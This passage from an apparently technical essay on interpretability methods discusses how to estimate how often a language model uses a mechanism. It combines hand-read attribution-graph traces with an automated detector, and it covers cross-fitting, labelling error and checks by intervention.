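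The method also requires a detector built without the traced prompts. A team that trains a probe on its 200 traces and then checks it on the same traces will underestimate how often the probe disagrees with them. It could train on half of them and check on the other half, but that wastes labels that take a lot of work to produce. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, instead divide the labelled data into several parts, train on all but one, check on the part left out, and repeat this for each part. They find that this consistently gives more precise results than setting aside some of the labels for training.

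### Does automation only move the error?

Using a language model to label graphs may replace sampling error with labelling error. A team that annotates 20 graphs by hand has a large sampling error, which it can calculate. If it has a language model annotate 10,000, the sampling error almost vanishes, but the labels may be wrong in ways that nobody has measured. In Patel and colleagues' arithmetic graphs, for example, the annotator almost never named the mechanisms that earlier case studies had found, so adding more graphs would have made the estimated rate look more certain without correcting it.

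This objection is right when the detector's labels are used alone, but in a two-stage design the traces remove the detector's bias. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to evaluating AI systems, notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight even when the predictions are biased. Bad labels do make the estimate less precise. In the extreme case, if an annotator never finds the mechanism, f = 0 on every prompt and the formula reduces to the average of the traces.

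The reply works only if the traces are right. Suppose the researchers who read them miss the mechanism on a third of the prompts where the model uses it, and never report it where the model doesn't. An estimate of 9% would then correspond to a true prevalence of 13.5%, however many prompts the detector covers. Ameisen and colleagues made many labelling mistakes, even on addition. For example, they thought one feature responded to sums ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

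The check is weakest when the person and the language model read the same graph, because both will miss any step for which the transcoder has no feature. Testing the subset by intervening on the original model, preferably without using the transcoder's features, would be a more independent check. It may also take less labour than annotating by hand, because a program can repeat the intervention on every prompt once researchers have set the criterion for success.
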